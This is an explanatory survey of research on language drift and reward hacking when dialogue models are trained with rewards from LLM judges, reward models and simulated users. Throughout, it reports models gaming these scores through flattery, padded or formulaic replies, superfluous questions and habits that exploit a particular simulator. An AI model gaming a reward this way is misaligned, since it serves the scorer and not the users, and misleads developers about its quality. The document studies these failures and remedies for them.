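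A language model can score fluency, and a model that also sees the picture can score whether the words match it. To test for pragmatic drift, however, researchers have to compare the speaker's success with its trained partner against its success with a human listener. Lazaridou and colleagues used a game in which a speaker describes one of two similar clip-art scenes and a listener has to pick out the scene described.

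| Speaker | Trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98% | 50% |
| Imitates human captions, without a reward | 77% | 78% |
| Imitates captions, then trains on success | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model | 79% | 69% |
| Learns only to choose among captions from a fixed model | 83% | 86% |

People did no better than chance with the invented code. Training the caption model on success helped its partner but lowered human success from 78% to 62%. The speaker in the last row avoided this because the reward could change which caption it chose but not how it wrote captions.

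Pragmatic drift can occur even when the speaker only chooses among correct sentences. In another experiment, the speaker could use only captions that people had written for the target picture, which ruled out bad grammar and false descriptions. When training changed only how the speaker chose a caption, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When both partners could also change how they processed images, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96%, while human listeners' fell to 88%.

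In one of these games, the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had come to mean something more specific to the partners, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

The gap between the two listeners' success rates is only a rough measure of drift, because the listeners also differ in ability. The human success rate matters too, since a speaker can communicate equally badly with both.

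### Why fluent English can still mean the wrong thing

An obvious remedy is to add a reward for fluent English. In the translation game, Lee and colleagues used

reward = ln P(*German* | *English*) + β · ln P_LM(*English*)

where P_LM is the probability that a separate language model gives to the English sentence, and β sets its weight. The second term depends only on that sentence and not on the French that it should translate. A sentence about a punk on a rock can be as fluent as one about a child on a rock. In the button game, swapping "push red" and "push blue" would cost nothing, because both messages are ordinary English.

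The fluency reward raised English BLEU from 12.4 to 21.6, but the English text still lost some meaning. For example, the old man's black jacket became "a jacket". Stray quotation marks also appeared because they are common in the language model's training text.

A penalty for departing from the original model, usually a KL penalty, preserves word meanings better if the original model sees what the message describes. A captioner that sees a child would rarely write "punk", so using that word incurs a large penalty. The trained model can still use it if the new meaning earns enough reward. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, the penalty raised human success from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% for imitation alone.

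Lee and colleagues instead used images to preserve meaning, adding a reward for how well a separate model could match the English sentence to the caption's picture. Combined with the fluency reward, this improved both translations, and they found no word swaps like "punk" for "child". The picture reward alone raised English BLEU only to 14.2, so the fluency reward was still needed. The picture reward also helps only with meanings that a picture can show, so it wouldn't catch a booking changed from Friday to Saturday.

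### Returning to imitation

Another group of remedies makes the model keep practising human language. Earlier researchers alternated between imitating human text and training on the reward. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tested a version that does both at once by minimising

task loss + α × imitation loss

A larger α keeps the model closer to human text. Their own method, seeded iterated learning, doesn't reuse the human text. It repeats four steps:

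1. Copy the current model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher and its partner on task success for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher write new messages, and train the student briefly to imitate them.
4. Train the partner to understand the updated student.

In the translation game, the teacher trained for 4,000 steps and the student imitated it for only 200. Such brief imitation should pass on regular patterns more easily than odd habits. Lu and colleagues found some support for this, since the student's English was usually more fluent than its teacher's. When they stopped the cycle of training and imitation and continued with the reward alone, the English deteriorated at once.

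The table gives BLEU scores for both sets of translation experiments.

| Experiment and training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| With fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| With fluency and picture rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |
| Lu and colleagues: before joint training | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Task reward only | 14.5 | 27.1 |
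| Task reward and imitation, α = 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 |

Both forms of imitation kept English BLEU at its original level without lowering the German score. The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because the researchers trained the models differently and Lee and colleagues limited the length of the English messages. With a similar limit, Lu and colleagues' reward-only model still scored 23.4 on English, so part of the drift was excess words.

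With α at 0.1, the English score fell to 19.2; at 5, it rose to 30.8, but the German score dropped to 24.6. In a follow-up, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same researchers found that English suddenly deteriorated after about 150,000 steps of combined imitation and reward training, and that a larger α only delayed this collapse. The scores in the table come from the point in training with the best German score, so they can miss a later collapse.

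Seeded iterated learning didn't collapse, but its models gave lower probabilities to human translations. Training the teacher to imitate human text as well reduced this problem without causing a collapse.

BLEU also fails to detect some broken language. One caption produced with seeded iterated learning described a man "doing the datadon a black barbecue". When 22 people who could see the French compared translations, they preferred the original model and both imitation methods to reward-only training 75% to 88% of the time. There were too few comparisons to rank the three preferred systems against each other.

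Starting with English and giving each teacher little time to drift protects against consistent swaps in meaning, such as using "red" for blue and "blue" for red. Imitating a teacher gives no special protection, because the swapped language is as regular as ordinary English and a student can learn it just as easily.

Jacob and colleagues address swaps by giving one executor several instructors with different tasks. In their button game, a second instructor's task reverses the correct buttons. If the executor starts with *e* above one half and both instructors start the same way, their effects on the executor cancel at first. Each instructor then learns to use the executor's existing meanings, and the executor can't drift into the reversed code.

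They also tested this in a strategy game, where an instructor gives orders such as "build a spearman" and an executor controls the units. After training on one set of rules, the pair won 65.7% of games, but the executor won only 48.4% when paired with an instructor trained to imitate people. Training on three sets of rules raised these figures to 76.5% and 60.7%. The imitating instructor was also a weaker strategist, so the drop isn't due to drift alone.

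Jacob and colleagues found direct evidence of drift in the executor's actions. The executor sometimes built spearmen when told to build swordsmen, probably because spearmen were slightly stronger, so the misunderstanding helped it win. Training on several sets of rules reduced such mismatches by about a third.

### Drift in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes intermediate text before its answer and reads that text as it continues. Because the same model does both, rewarding only the answer trains the writer and the reader together. Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied whether this changes the language of the reasoning in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, given here by a program that checks the final answer.

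They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either this reward or imitation of written solutions. They then cut the reasoning off at different points and had three other small models guess the trained model's final answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the question. A guess counted as right if it matched that answer, even if the answer was wrong.

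The last column below gives the area between the legibility curves for reward training and imitation, comparing versions with similar accuracy. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation.

| Model | Correct before training | After reward training | After imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
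| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

Sullivan and Koller attribute the pattern to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reward training than after imitation, which suggests that each copy had developed its own habits.

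This is modest evidence for the explanation, because only one of the three models already knew the task, and that model also differed from the others in other ways. The measure also reflects style as well as drift, since a wordy solution may reveal its answer later than a short one. In one example, Llama called a $100 grooming bill "the total cost of the dog" but still calculated the discount correctly. The phrase may have changed its meaning, or Llama, a weak model, may have been confused.

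Sullivan and Koller also prove that answer-only rewards set no upper limit on drift, while imitation does. They prove too that limiting drift limits the highest possible reward, but this doesn't show that readable reasoning must be less accurate. They define drift over the reasoning and the answer together, as the KL divergence from human language. A model that always answered correctly would give zero probability to the wrong answers people sometimes give, so its measured drift would be infinite even if it wrote perfect English. Better evidence for a trade-off comes from DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model. Sullivan and Koller report that a penalty for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance.

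None of their experiments measured the replies that users read. Sullivan and Koller say drift in those replies frustrates users, and point to tools that translate the style of Anthropic's Claude models into plain English. One turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge." This shows that some replies contain needless jargon, but not how common it is or whether reward training caused it. Testing the effect of reward training would mean giving people replies from before and after it and checking whether they can act on them correctly.

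## How is interaction quality scored, and how are the scores gamed?

Interaction quality is how well a conversation goes for the user apart from task success, in areas such as effort, flow and clarity. Suppose the restaurant assistant writes in plain English and books the right table, but asks for the day twice and adds a paragraph of reassurance each time. The database check passes, so only a person or a model that rates the conversation itself can lower the score for these faults.

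### Expert ratings after each exchange

Alexander Schmitt and Stefan Ultes developed the Interaction Quality scale, a standard instrument for spoken dialogue. After each exchange in a recorded dialogue, experts rate the whole conversation so far from 5 (satisfied) down to 1 (extremely unsatisfied). Experts do the rating instead of users because users' own ratings vary so much. Unlike PARADISE, the scale needs neither a questionnaire nor a record of task success. In early work, expert ratings correlated with those of 38 users at 0.66, so they reflect much of what users feel but not all of it.

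Interaction quality models are usually trained on 200 calls to a bus information line. Three experts rated each of the 4,885 turns on a five-point scale, and the median of their ratings is the label. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (Ultes, 2020) reports that human raters achieve an unweighted average recall of 0.69, compared with 0.2 for guessing. This measure is the share of turns with a given rating that the rater identifies correctly, averaged over the five ratings.

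Ultes trained a neural network to predict the rating from details of each exchange, such as whether speech recognition worked and whether the system repeated a question. On dialogues excluded from training, the network scored 0.54, and its prediction was within one point of the actual rating 94% of the time. Versions of the network scored up to 0.78 when parts of the same dialogue could appear in both the training and the test data, as earlier studies had allowed. This overlap may also have inflated the 61.6% that Schmitt, Schatz and Minker reported for an early estimator in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*.

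To train a dialogue system, Ultes turned the prediction for the final turn into a reward:

reward = 5 × (*iq* − 1) − *T*

Here *iq* is the predicted rating and *T* is the number of turns. A six-turn dialogue earns a reward of 9 if its rating is 4, and a reward of 4 if its rating is 3. An error of one point in the rating, which Ultes considers minor, therefore changes the reward as much as five extra turns would. The dialogues in his experiments averaged only five to nine turns.

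He compared this reward with the usual reward for task success in five simulated booking and shopping tasks. Average success hardly differed. With a 30% error rate in what the system heard, success was 82% with the quality reward and 83% with the success reward, while the quality reward shortened dialogues from 8.2 turns to 7.7. It also raised predicted quality by about 0.2 points, but the network that made those predictions had also supplied the reward. In one restaurant task, success was 84% with the quality reward, down from 90% with the success reward.

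These results show little sign of gaming, but the system could only choose among 16 to 25 kinds of action, such as requesting or confirming a detail. A language model can write anything, so it has many more ways to raise a score.

### Rubrics and learned preferences

The rater for a language model is usually another model, called an LLM judge. A rubric gives the judge a written list of criteria for scoring one reply or a whole conversation. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) point out that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. They also cite evidence that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate model replies with a shared rubric, even after calibration. An LLM judge therefore can't agree closely with all of them.

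How well LLM judges match people depends on what they score. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared judges with human annotators on 50 samples from everyday conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the annotators better on a reply's content than on the qualities that belong to interaction. Its correlation with them was above 0.5 on whether the reply meant the same as a person's actual reply and on whether it contained the same information, but only 0.34 on the reply's intention and 0.35 on its style, even after much work on the prompts.

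A reward model trained on preferences needs no list of criteria. Training fits its score *r* to people's choices so that

P(people prefer *A* to *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))

Baldo and colleagues score replies with a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, which picks the preferred reply in 78.5% of test pairs. The model scores one reply at a time, given the conversation before it. If one reply scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. The score can reflect qualities that the psychologists would struggle to put into words, but also habits that merely tend to accompany good replies.

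### A simulated user's feelings

In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user does the rating. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays this user, given a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model being trained, DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how the reply would make this person feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message. The conversation ends after at most ten turns, or earlier if the user reaches the emotional goal or the score falls to zero. The reward is the final score divided by 100.

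Wang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because the simulator reasons explicitly from the persona, the goal and the conversation to decide each change in emotion. That makes the score easier to inspect, but nobody can check it against a fact, as they could with a booking. The simulator is in effect an LLM judge that also plays the user. In earlier work, its scores correlated strongly with an established psychological questionnaire and with ratings of empathy, but that doesn't establish that the scores stay accurate once a model has trained to raise them.

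A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained on 500 emotional-support scenarios. The best version, which used PPO and wrote out its reasoning before each reply, approached the strongest commercial models of mid-2025 on a test with the same kind of simulated user as in training. It did less well in everyday chat.

| Model | Emotional support | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
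| The same model after training | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The trained model beats o3 by 16.5 points on emotional support and trails it by 20.9 in chat. Some of this difference comes from training only on support conversations. But DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, so some of the 66-point gain could come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds well to.

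Praise and expressions of deep empathy became much more frequent during training, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues argue that the model was not gaming the score, because its replies did not simply get longer as the scores rose. This rules out gaming the score through longer replies, but not through flattery. Praise can comfort an unhappy person, but it can also be the easiest way to raise a simulated user's score, and the score is the same in both cases. An LLM judge did rate the trained models higher on five abilities, including insight and giving useful suggestions, which is some evidence that they learned to do more than praise.

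### Scoring when to speak

A voice assistant can give a good answer and still fail by speaking at the wrong time. Many recent voice assistants are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and speak at the same time. *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a pause, which is a silence within one speaker's turn, from a gap, which is a silence between two speakers' turns. An assistant that mistakes a pause for a gap will interrupt a user who says "a table for four on... Friday". Assistants can also stop talking when the user merely says "uh-huh", wait too long before answering, or keep talking when the user tries to interrupt.

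Chen and colleagues' reward model takes as input a recording with the two speakers on separate tracks. It writes one analysis of what the assistant said and another of its timing, then gives a score of 1 if content and timing are both acceptable and 0 otherwise. They chose a binary score over a graded one partly because people agree more often on yes-or-no ratings. The training data contain 6,361 synthetic dialogues, in which a program controls each overlap and silence, and 389 real recordings.

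The reward model was correct on 98.5% of synthetic dialogues like those in its training data, but on only 77.3% of 44 real conversations between people and voice assistants. GPT-4o was correct on 68.2% of the real conversations, a difference of four. Training the reward model without real recordings lowered its accuracy on these conversations to 56.8%, so synthetic timing errors are a poor substitute for real ones. For the real conversations, Chen and colleagues asked seven participants to stage good and bad examples and then label them, which probably made the errors clearer than those in ordinary use.

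Chen and colleagues haven't yet trained a voice assistant on this score. The reward model misjudges almost a quarter of real conversations, so an assistant trained on it would have plenty of mistakes to exploit.

### What a model learns from a weak judge

Gandhi and colleagues observed this kind of exploitation directly. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. An untrained copy of the same model judged each prediction against the person's actual reply, giving up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the information. They chose this judge because its scores on these two criteria correlated with those of Claude Opus 4.5 at more than 0.5.

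The reward rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the model reasoned before replying and 1.4 when it didn't. Two annotators compared the model's replies with human replies without knowing which was which. Before training, the model had a win rate of 36.5%. After training on the judge's scores, it won no comparisons, with or without reasoning. Training it to imitate the human replies instead raised the win rate to 47.25%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

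Gandhi and colleagues list the tricks that raised the judge's score:

- very long replies
- needless reaffirmation of details from the conversation
- superfluous clarifying questions
- several alternative replies in brackets
- word-for-word repetition of recent turns

Several of these would work because the completeness score doesn't penalize extra information. If the person's reply was "Friday suits me", a generated reply that mentions Friday, Saturday and Sunday still contains all the information in it. Restating the conversation also works, since the next reply often reuses something from it. Two of the tricks, reaffirming details and asking for clarification, look like grounding acts.

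Filters against the simpler tricks and a length-based reward led to new tricks. The aim was to imitate people, so a long, accommodating reply counts as a failure even where a user might welcome it from an assistant. The annotators' verdict still shows that the judge's agreement with Claude meant little after training, because Gandhi and colleagues had measured it on ordinary replies, while training steered the model towards unusual replies that the judge scored too highly.

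### "Okay" in a counselling dialogue

A reward model trained on better data can fail more subtly, as Baldo and colleagues found when they trained a counselling model on the psychologists' preferences. They started with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model already trained on clinical examples, and used GRPO to train it to write the next reply in conversations from a private set of 10,000 samples.

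The MindEval benchmark tested whether the replies really improved. In it, the model counsels 50 simulated patients for ten turns each, and a judge rates every conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. At first, the reward-model score and the benchmark score rose together. The reward-model score then kept rising while the benchmark score fell, from a peak of 3.69 to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of training.

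Meanwhile, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer, and more of them ended by offering the client two options. In one conversation, a client said their irritation with someone had "kinda" taken over. The trained model summarised the client's week at length, mentioned that morning's family brunch and listed three techniques to try.

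Each of these habits can be harmless in a single reply. A psychologist comparing two replies has no reason to reject one because it begins with "Okay", but a client who reads the word at the start of most messages will notice. The reward model is trained on preferences between single replies, which contain little information about repetition. Similarly, when Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model on readers' preferences, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt.

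### Penalties written during training

Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent replies with their reward-model scores and looks for flaws in the replies that scored above average.
2. It describes a flaw as a penalty, with evidence from at least two different prompts. A second check discards the penalty if an existing one already covers it.
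3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6, checks every new reply against all active penalties.
4. Dynalize drops a penalty once the sampled replies no longer trigger it.

The reward for a reply *y* to a conversation *x* is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_RM(*x*, *y*) − λ · Σⱼ *h*ⱼ(*x*, *y*)

where *r*_RM is the reward model's score, *h*ⱼ is 1 if the reply shows flaw *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is 0.5. Suppose a long reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler and stacks three questions, while a short one scores 0.9 and has no listed flaw. The penalties reduce the long reply's reward to 0.4, so training now favours the short one. By the preference formula, half a point is the gap at which psychologists should prefer one reply to another 62% of the time, so each penalty can overrule a mild preference but not a strong one.

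GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for the counsellor over 200 steps. They covered stacked questions, filler before a question, unrequested explanations of how a technique works and too many dashes. The word "okay" spread just as it had without penalties, until a penalty for it took effect. In the conversation about irritation, the model trained with penalties briefly asked the client to describe what had happened as the feeling built up.

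| MindEval criterion | Reward model alone, at its best | Reward model alone, at the end | With penalties, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Natural, unformulaic communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
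| Average | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.84 |

The criterion for natural communication accounted for about half of the decline without penalties and about half of Dynalize's lead at the end. The penalties mostly prevented formulaic replies and improved clinical accuracy only slightly. Stopping training at the best point would also have recovered two thirds of the lead, but a developer can find that point only by testing saved versions on an outside benchmark.

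Baldo and colleagues also checked both models' final replies for the 20 flaws. Over 90% of replies from the model trained without penalties had at least one flaw, and they averaged more than four, compared with an average of fewer than two for the Dynalize model. This comparison is biased towards Dynalize, because its model was trained to avoid exactly these flaws, as identified by the same judge. The better evidence of reward hacking is that the average number of flaws per reply almost tripled during the run without penalties, even though that run didn't use the list of flaws in training.

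### Longer conversations and a better reward model

The problem persisted when Baldo and colleagues trained the counsellor over several turns, with up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model now had the counsellor's earlier replies as input and could have given a fourth "Okay" a lower score. But the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing, and many of the same habits appeared. With penalties, the benchmark score stayed high.

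This result doesn't rule out every conversation-level reward. The reward for each conversation was the average of four scores for individual replies, so it still depended on a model trained to compare single replies. A reward for how the patient was doing at the end might have led to different behaviour, or to different hacks.

They also tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so training examples. In each new pair, the better reply had none of the listed flaws and the worse one had at least one. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a new counsellor with the retrained reward model, its benchmark score rose and fell as before, but with mostly different flaws, such as curt sign-offs like "Talk soon". Test accuracy didn't predict this because the test pairs didn't contain the replies that the new counsellor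 learned to produce.

### What Dynalize depends on

Dynalize relies less on the reward model and more on other language models. GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and graded the conversations, so it might have given replies higher grades just for avoiding the flaws it had listed. When Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, Dynalize's lead at the end was 0.46 and 0.64, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2. One grader's bias therefore doesn't explain the result, though all three could be marking replies down for things that patients don't mind.

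The list of flaws also comes from GLM 5.2. It includes restating the client's words for three or more sentences and offering a choice between two directions. Counsellors may do either for good reasons, and repeating information back is among the strongest forms of grounding. If a penalty is wrong, training will remove a useful habit from most conversations, and the reward-model score may barely fall.

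That experiment compares one training run with another, and outsiders can't repeat it because the counselling data and the reward model are private. The creative-writing experiment used public data and gave a similar result, with scores of 60.8 out of 100 with penalties and 56.0 without. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can't stop a hack until it appears in the model's replies, that checking every reply adds computation, and that they trained on only one kind of task at a time.

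### Stronger judges and separate scores

Gandhi and colleagues found that all of their model's tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5 than on the small judge. Claude was too expensive to use in training, so the model had been trained only against the small judge. Training against Claude would instead favor tricks that work on Claude, though these might take longer to find. A strong judge is more clearly useful outside training, for grading occasional samples from a model that wasn't trained on its scores.

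Training with a stricter judge doesn't always produce a better model. Wang and colleagues also trained a model with a more demanding simulated user, who revealed less and accepted only 33% of the model's approaches instead of 52%. In tests with demanding users, this model scored 44.7, while the one trained with the easier user scored 59.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model gets too little useful feedback from a user it can rarely satisfy. A judge that is a strong general model may also lack the specific abilities needed to assess a conversation. When a voice assistant cut a user off in one of Chen and colleagues' recordings, GPT-4o described the exchange as smooth.

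Separate scores can help when each covers something the others miss. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained voice assistants with rewards for content, audio quality and consistent emotion. Training on a single reward mainly improved the quality it measured, while training on the rewards together improved both content and the naturalness of the audio. None of these rewards covered turn-taking.

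Adding a separate score stops a hack only if the hack lowers that score. Gandhi and colleagues' judge gave two separate scores, and long replies could raise both. If designers sum the scores, a model can make up for interrupting people by giving better answers. Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing score prevents this but, like Cao and colleagues' six conditions, gives a weak assistant no credit for partial improvement.

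Any set of scores is also likely to be incomplete. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, experts rated whole dialogues and also labelled attributes such as goal completion and user sentiment. The paper reports that such attributes do not fully account for a dialogue's overall quality. A model could therefore improve on every attribute in a designer's list while the conversation gets worse in some other way.

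## Does training with simulated users carry over to people?

A model that trains with a simulated user learns which replies work on that simulator. Suppose the restaurant assistant asks, "Anything else I should know?" A simulator with the full goal in its prompt may well mention both the coeliac guest and the nine o'clock train. A person may say no because she hasn't thought about the train yet. The assistant can therefore earn the full reward in training with one vague question and never learn to ask about diet or time. The task check is still correct, because the table does suit the simulated user.

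### How errors in the simulated user add up

One way to avoid simulated users is to train on fixed contexts, where the model writes the next reply to a recorded conversation. The user's messages are real, but the model never experiences what its own replies lead to. Live interaction removes that problem but introduces errors by the simulator. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the harm these errors can do, in the same form as their bound for differences between policies:

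|*J*_real(π) − *J*_sim(π)| ≤ *R*_max · Σᵢ (*H* − *i*) · δᵢ

*J*_real and *J*_sim are the average total rewards that the same policy earns with real and simulated users. δᵢ measures how much the simulator's likely next messages differ from those of real users at turn *i*. As before, *H* is the number of turns and *R*_max is the largest reward for a turn. If *R*_max is 1 and δ is 0.1 at every turn, the gap between *J*_real and *J*_sim is at most 1.5 out of a possible 5 in a five-turn conversation, and at most 5.5 out of 10 in a ten-turn conversation.

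These are upper limits, and δ doesn't distinguish harmless errors from serious ones. A simulator that never makes typing mistakes may differ a lot from people without affecting the reward much, but one that accepts bad work does more damage. In Wang and colleagues' example, the assistant proposes a badly flawed edit to a document, and a simulated user praises it where a person would ask for a revision. They found that prompted simulators often accepted wrong answers or gave away the correct one too early.

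Their remedy is to train the simulator to imitate users in recorded conversations, then freeze it and train the assistant with it. They report that training through live interaction beat training on fixed contexts on several dialogue tasks, and that the better simulator improved results further. The bounds alone don't guarantee either result, and with a poor enough simulator, fixed contexts could be safer.

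### Changing only the simulator

To test how much the simulator matters, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulator. All the simulators were versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The simplest was prompted to role-play a user with a given goal. A second began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and a third also received a random persona, such as an impatient user. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model to imitate users' messages in WildChat.

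They first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations in which the assistant writes only the final reply. Judges not used in training assessed each reply against a checklist of about 11 items written for that conversation. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more items than the other reply.

| Simulator in training | Wins against the untrained assistant | Checklist items met |
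|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Role-player | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% | 61.5% |

Conversations with the fine-tuned simulator also began with real opening messages. In the table, these openings appear to account for about a third of the simulator's advantage over the simplest role-player (4.5 of 13 points), and the later messages for the rest. Personas added little.

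The advantage was largest in creative writing, where the share of checklist items met was 12.9 percentage points higher for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator than for the one trained with the simplest role-player. In mathematics and coding, the difference wasn't statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mostly on the ability to solve the problem, which training with a more realistic simulated user does little to improve.

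A larger role-player didn't help much. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer, stronger one of 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate from 61.3% to 63.3%, which is within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that won 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons, with nearly all of the gain coming between 14 and 32 billion. A stronger role-player writes more fluently, but the weaker one was already fluent enough. A larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages better, so the assistant trains with a closer imitation of them.

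In the test with people, 283 participants recruited through Prolific each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement. For at least five turns, they saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
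| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

People had no detectable preference for the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one, although a small benefit remains possible. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and aware of context, but some found its replies too long. They called the role-player's assistant thorough but stiff, with too many bullet points.

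This is the most direct evidence that the choice of simulator affects how well training carries over to people, but Suh and colleagues tested only the simplest role-player with people, and the version with personas might have done better. Writing was also the kind of task on which the simulators differed most in the benchmark. Both assistants continued from whichever reply the participant had chosen, so neither conducted a whole conversation on its own. The participants' preferences are therefore closer to a next-turn comparison than to the conversation-level reward used in training.

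The result also doesn't rule out training a useful assistant with a role-player. CollabLLM's simulator was a prompted model too, and its user study found small gains.

### High scores that depend on the training partner

An assistant that exploits one simulator's habits should do worse with another. Suh and colleagues tested for this by pairing each assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. One was a second fine-tuned simulator, built from later WildChat conversations with different assistants. The scores below are the judges' average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 100.

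| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when the role-player is the user, so a developer who tested only with the simulator used in training would see no reason to prefer either. With the fine-tuned simulators, their scores differ by almost 10 points. In a similar comparison that used the role-player and real opening messages, the gap between the two assistants grew as conversations got longer, which is consistent with errors accumulating over turns.

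Testing an assistant with a simulator it did not train with can still exaggerate progress. With the second fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the role-player beat the untrained one by about 12 points, yet people had no clear preference between the two. Scores from the unfamiliar simulator put the assistants in a sensible order but did not predict the size of the benefit.

In an experiment for LOGIGEN, Zeng and colleagues varied how predictable a simulated customer was by changing its temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. They trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of their customer-service tasks, without first training them by imitation. For one agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at a temperature of 0.1, which makes its replies nearly the same each time; for the other, the temperature was 1.0. They then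 tested both agents on tau2-bench with DeepSeek-V3.2 and with GPT-4.1 as the customer.

| | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | Higher, and rose faster | Lower |
| Test with DeepSeek-V3.2 | High throughout | No decline |
| Test with GPT-4.1 | Shop score peaked at about step 600–700, then fell sharply | Stable or improving, eventually better than at 0.1 |

The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't state the scores. The agent trained with the predictable customer kept its high score with that customer while getting worse with GPT-4.1. This suggests it had specialised rather than simply become a worse model, and it shows why a higher training reward can mislead.

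LOGIGEN's reward comes from the state of the database, so a biased judge can't explain this. The agent completed the tasks, but in ways that depended on how DeepSeek-V3.2 responded. Zeng and colleagues suggest it may have learned phrasings that drew extra hints from the simulator, although they don't show this with transcripts. Both test customers were language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a temperature of 1.0 produces enough variety to prepare the agent for people.

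### People in place of simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated users differ from people by running tau-bench with both. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in the benchmark's 165 tasks, with three conversations for each task. GPT-5.2 served as the agent for both the people and the 31 language models that played the same customers.

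They summarised the comparison in an index from 0 to 100. Four of its six parts compare behaviour, using measures such as the share of polite messages. For each measure, with *M* the simulator's value and *P* the people's, the score is

100 × 2 · min(*M*, *P*) / (*M* + *P*)

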